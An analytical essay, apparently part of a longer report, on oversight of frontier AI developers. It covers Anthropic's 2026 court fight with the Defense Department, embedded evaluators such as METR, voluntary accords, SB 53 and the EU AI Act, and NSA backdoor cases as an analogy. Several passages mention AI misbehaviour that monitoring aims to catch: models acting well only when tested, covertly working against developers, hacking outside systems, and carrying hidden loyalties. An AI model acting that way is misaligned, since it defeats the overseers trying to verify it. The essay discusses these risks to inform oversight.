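The founders of a single project could make its safeguards harder to drop by giving outsiders physical control of something it needs. Forethought's plan to split the key to the weights is one example. It would help to agree on such measures early, because leaders who don't yet know who will control the most powerful AI have more reason to accept limits than someone who already controls it.

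### Anthropic and the Defense Department

When Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop its limits on military use, the armed forces had other AI suppliers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to help with offensive hacking. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", which broadly means letting AI kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical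 means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the military used the model.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

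On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

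Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on non-military work. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

In California, Anthropic won on nearly every claim on 27 August. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for the designation under the relevant law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect, and its remaining complaint was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. The judge agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

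An appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case. The judges did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during an armed conflict. On 25 September, the court ruled against the company by two votes to one and upheld the designation (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

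Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the majority held that its good intentions made no difference. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had meant sabotage and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the department's demands or be called a national security threat. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the law in that case defined the risk more narrowly.

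On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, and in November it was still waiting for an answer. Morse (2026) thinks they probably will rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

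### A check on the state or a veto over it

On one reading, a private company did what a citizen would want by refusing to help with mass surveillance at home and with weapons that kill without human judgement, both of which would be useful to someone planning a coup. Its refusal also made the dispute public and let judges examine the government's reasons. Employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, as did a group of former military leaders.

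The opposing view is that an unelected company tried to overrule an elected government. Trump wrote that decisions about how to fight wars belong to the commander-in-chief. Deciding which kinds of surveillance are lawful is a job for Congress. The power to refuse bad orders would also let a company refuse good ones. The department was particularly worried by an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the questions to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said publicly that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions.

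The complaint about a veto seems overstated, because the government could buy AI elsewhere. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Defense Department was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work. This also means that Anthropic's refusal could prevent little. If Anthropic had been the only developer, its refusal would have been a real veto, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to take control of the company.

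Several suppliers can restrain a government only if more than one will refuse its demands. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for rejecting Pentagon demands. If that threat makes the other developers agree to everything, having many of them will do little to prevent this kind of abuse. A government may reasonably stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. Barring the company's other customers from dealing with it is much stronger pressure, and the California judge was right to treat the two differently.

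### Ten chances of disaster or one

People who favour a single project can reply that every extra developer, like every extra laboratory in Bengio's network, adds another chance of disaster. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A single developer with a 9% chance would be nine times as risky as any one of them, but still slightly safer than all ten together.

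In practice, the failures would not be independent, because developers hire from the same universities and use similar methods. In the extreme case, either the same flaw would cause all ten to fail or none would fail. The total risk would then be 1%, making the single developer the more dangerous choice. Good regulation could also reduce the risk as much as a merger. If it cut each of ten independent developers' risk from 1% to 0.3%, the total would fall to about 3%.

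A Western merger would also leave China's developers in place. Suppose four of the ten are Chinese and the other six merge into one project with a 3% risk. The total risk falls from 9.6% to 6.8%. But if the four Chinese developers race to keep up and their risk doubles to 2% each, the total rises to 10.5%, higher than before the merger.

One careless developer can cause a catastrophe however careful the rest are, but rivals with similar AI can help a government resist a developer that tries to take over. The risk of a power grab therefore doesn't rise with the number of developers in the same way. Suppose that the chance of someone seizing power permanently is 2% with ten developers and 10% with a single project, leaving China aside. Combining these figures with the original risks of catastrophe gives a total risk of about 11.4% with ten developers and 12.7% with one. The single project would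 be safer only if its risk of a power grab were below about 8.6%.

This calculation treats a permanent dictatorship and any other catastrophe as equally bad. Someone who thinks human extinction would be far worse should accept a higher risk of dictatorship to avoid extinction.

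## How outsiders can check a developer

Whether one project builds advanced AI or ten do, people outside need a way to tell a careful developer from one that only claims to be careful. They can test a finished model if the developer sells it. Other things are much harder to see from outside:

| What to check | What outsiders can see | What takes inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How the finished model behaves in tests | Whether earlier versions misbehaved, and whether training rewarded them for it |
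| Security | The developer's description of its defences | Who can copy the weights, and whether staff notice a practice break-in |
| Internal use | Incidents that the developer announces or that hit somebody else | Logs of what its AI agents did, and which systems they could reach |
| Release decisions | Whether a safety report came out with the model | Who objected, and why managers overruled them |

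### Reports, tests, audits and whistleblowers

In a risk report, a developer describes the dangers of its models and argues that its safeguards are good enough. Publishing one commits the company to claims that others can test later, but the company decides what to include. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might well be higher. The non-profit METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close that guess was to 2.

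Outside testers can look for dangers that a developer missed or left out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write while they work. But a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face raised another difficulty, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Testing only the model may underestimate an agent, which is the model plus the software around it, because a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

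An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard. This suits security, where an auditor can check whether anyone outside an approved list can copy the weights, but it is less suited to loss of control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. She thinks that for now outsiders should investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can.

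Often only employees know that managers ignored a warning. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No test of a finished model would have revealed that. But the public learned of the dismissed warnings only after the hacking, and staff who speak up may risk their careers. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

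### Amodei's embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and study its training process as well as the finished models. He considers this the key to verifying any agreement to slow down, and he committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

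Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides which information falls into those categories. The company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

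These terms are an improvement on the earlier ones, which let Anthropic block publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those earlier terms. Anthropic didn't remove anything, but the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from.

METR published its first findings from the new arrangement on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered the speed of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic removed most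 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's report. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December but summarised METR's main findings. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. White accepted that the cuts make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

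Byrne's request seems reasonable. Anthropic's reason for keeping the evidence from its rivals doesn't apply to legislators who promise to keep it secret. Every extra copy makes a leak more likely, but a few committee members could read the report at Anthropic's London office.

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed two months later with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but thinks they fall short of that promise. Each group will study particular questions, with the access OpenAI thinks those questions need. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developer. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the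 information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who can dismiss them

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks voluntary monitoring will fail. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also expects the pay gap to make the evaluators less independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who sit beside its staff, do similar work and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to join them, and an evaluator hoping for a job there has a reason not to offend anyone.

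In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the case against METR in particular. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though part of that chain is guesswork. Anthropic can also ask METR to leave at any time.

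METR says on its website that developers give it free access to their models. Anthropic's criteria require an evaluator to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. Free access may count as such dependence, because METR could hardly evaluate AI models without access to them.

So far, though, METR has not behaved as if Anthropic had captured it. METR (2026) concluded in a May review that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research. It left that review online beside a milder one, written after Anthropic had agreed to changes. Its comments on the early warning threshold in November were also unwelcome. But all this happened while METR thought the risk was low. Telling a company that its next model was too dangerous to train would take more courage, and would give the company more reason to find another evaluator.

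Cotra, who works at METR, argues instead that if evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can judge their work, and a company gains little by picking a friendly evaluator. This works only to the extent that the company lets evaluators publish. Readers of the November assessment had to take much of it on trust.

The sheer number of sessions makes rare failures harder for outsiders to find than common ones. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of its sessions, a team that reads 300 chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it misbehaves in one session out of 100,000, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the team would need to read about 300,000 sessions to get back to 95%. A small team can therefore catch common failures by itself, but to find rare ones it needs AI to search the records, and it has to trust that AI.

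### Bank supervisors and Arthur Andersen

Government examiners work all year inside the largest American banks. A bank can't keep records from them or choose which examiners it gets. If they find something dangerous, their agency can fine the bank, order changes and remove managers. National banks pay for this through fees to their regulator, so an industry can fund its own inspectors without hiring them. The law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they oversaw for a year after they leave the agency.

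A regulator could answer many of Karpf's objections by charging AI developers a fee and paying evaluators well. A hundred evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, about 0.1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Regulators may not use the legal powers they have. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its staff had been slow to see how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. Examiners also keep nearly everything they find secret, so outsiders usually don't learn that examiners missed something until the bank fails. METR has much less power over Anthropic than an examiner has over a bank, but it has told the public more.

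Karpf thinks embedded evaluators would end up closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's auditors had offices inside Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had once worked for Andersen. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. When Carl Bass, an accounting expert at the firm, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

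American law required Enron to have an independent audit, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed because Enron chose it, paid it and could replace it. In 2002 Congress set up a board to inspect auditors, stopped them from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and made directors outside management responsible for hiring them. A law that required embedded evaluators but let each developer pick its own would create the same conflict of interest. METR sells no consulting and takes no fees, which makes it a better auditor than Andersen was, but Anthropic still chose it.

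### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The first is the company's own monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment, during training and in use. The company looks for dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and keeps its models from breaking into other people's systems. The other three layers are an internal team that checks this monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

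The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws might make sense eventually. The companies commit to meeting regularly to agree on standards. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

Large banks organise their controls in much the same way, except that government examiners back up the auditors. Under the accord, nobody outside the company has the power to act if the board committee ignores what it is told. OpenAI presented its November agreements with evaluators as a way of keeping the accord, so the accord has had some effect.

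### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including testing models before release and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting unreleased weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

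A zero here means that a company published no evidence that it had kept the promise. The company may still have had good security, but a promise nobody can check is little help in telling careful companies from careless ones.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. Twelve had done so by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded those frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria were demanding, and the companies had never promised to meet all of them. Even so, a company could keep its promise by publishing a weak framework.

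Companies have also argued about what their promises meant. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no court or regulator had the authority to decide who was right.

### Rules with legal force

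California and the European Union now have binding rules for frontier developers:

| Rules | Who must follow them | What outsiders get | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An independent auditor's assessment for the board | None |
| California's SB 53 | Fully, developers with over $500 million in annual sales and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Published safety frameworks and model reports, and incident reports to the state | $1 million per violation |
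| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations | Documents and, if necessary, access to the model for EU officials | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, which few earlier rules covered.

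The California law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. It also protects employees who assess safety risks if they report a serious danger. But it doesn't require an outside audit, and its fines are small for companies as large as Anthropic, which spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

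The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. Most leading American developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should usually assess a model before its release. A company with $50 billion in annual sales could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion, which is large enough to influence its decisions.

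### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development as a whole. This partly answers Karpf's complaint two months earlier that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. Anthropic has also promised to propose, by 15 December, how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

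Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter. They also agree that it should leave liability law unchanged, so that a company that obeyed every regulation could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Karpf remains suspicious because Amodei asks the government to require what Anthropic already does. That would suit Anthropic, but it isn't an argument against the measures.

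The speed limit would be the hardest of the five to check. To enforce it, someone must measure how much AI contributes to a developer's research, which is the subject of the assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted. AI regulators could see this information in confidence, as bank examiners see banks' secrets, but the public would then have to trust the regulators.

### Checking the state

Governments withhold evidence too. Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* that the government justified its June 2026 export controls by citing the danger of jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic thought the danger was minimal, but the government never published its order, so outsiders had little basis for deciding who was right.

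Two disputes about the US National Security Agency (NSA) show how long such doubts can last. The agency breaks foreign codes and also helps to design the codes that protect American communications, so it has a reason to weaken the codes it recommends. (The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting reactors and regulating them.)

The NSA supplied the "seeds" for several elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in much of today's encryption, for a standard adopted in 2000. A public formula turns each seed into a curve. Anyone could check the formula, but the NSA never explained how it had picked the seeds. If it had secretly known of a weakness that affects one curve in a million, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. An NSA employee recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people who followed up on this couldn't reproduce them.

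In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had worked out where the curves' seeds came from in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed the result. It now looks much less likely that anyone deliberately searched for weak curves.

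The other case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the NSA promoted and the US standards agency approved in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and again nobody explained where they came from. At each step the generator uses a secret number *r* to compute two points, *rQ* and *rP*. It outputs most of the digits of *rQ* and uses *rP* to produce its next secret.

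In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points might know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person could multiply the output by *d* and get *d*(*rQ*) = *r*(*dQ*) = *rP*, which reveals the next secret and therefore all later output. The output is missing some digits, but this leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 made the suspicion much stronger, and the standards agency withdrew the method the next year. Cryptographers widely believe the method contained a backdoor.

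In 2015 the network company Juniper found that intruders had changed the value of *Q* in its firewalls, which could let them read private traffic. Someone else had found a use for the kind of weakness that a government might want for itself.

The two cases had looked much alike to outsiders because both involved unexplained numbers from the NSA. The agency could have settled the question about the seeds in 2000 by publishing the program that produced them. It didn't, and outsiders took 26 years to clear it of a suspicion that was probably wrong.

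A government AI project would raise the same doubts, and existing rules would help less. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. Checking a model for a hidden loyalty is also much harder than checking the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Its whole design was public, so two people could find the flaw with a little algebra. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights in that way. Evaluators would need to be present while the project chose its data and trained the model, and to answer to someone other than the officials in charge, such as a legislature or an allied government.
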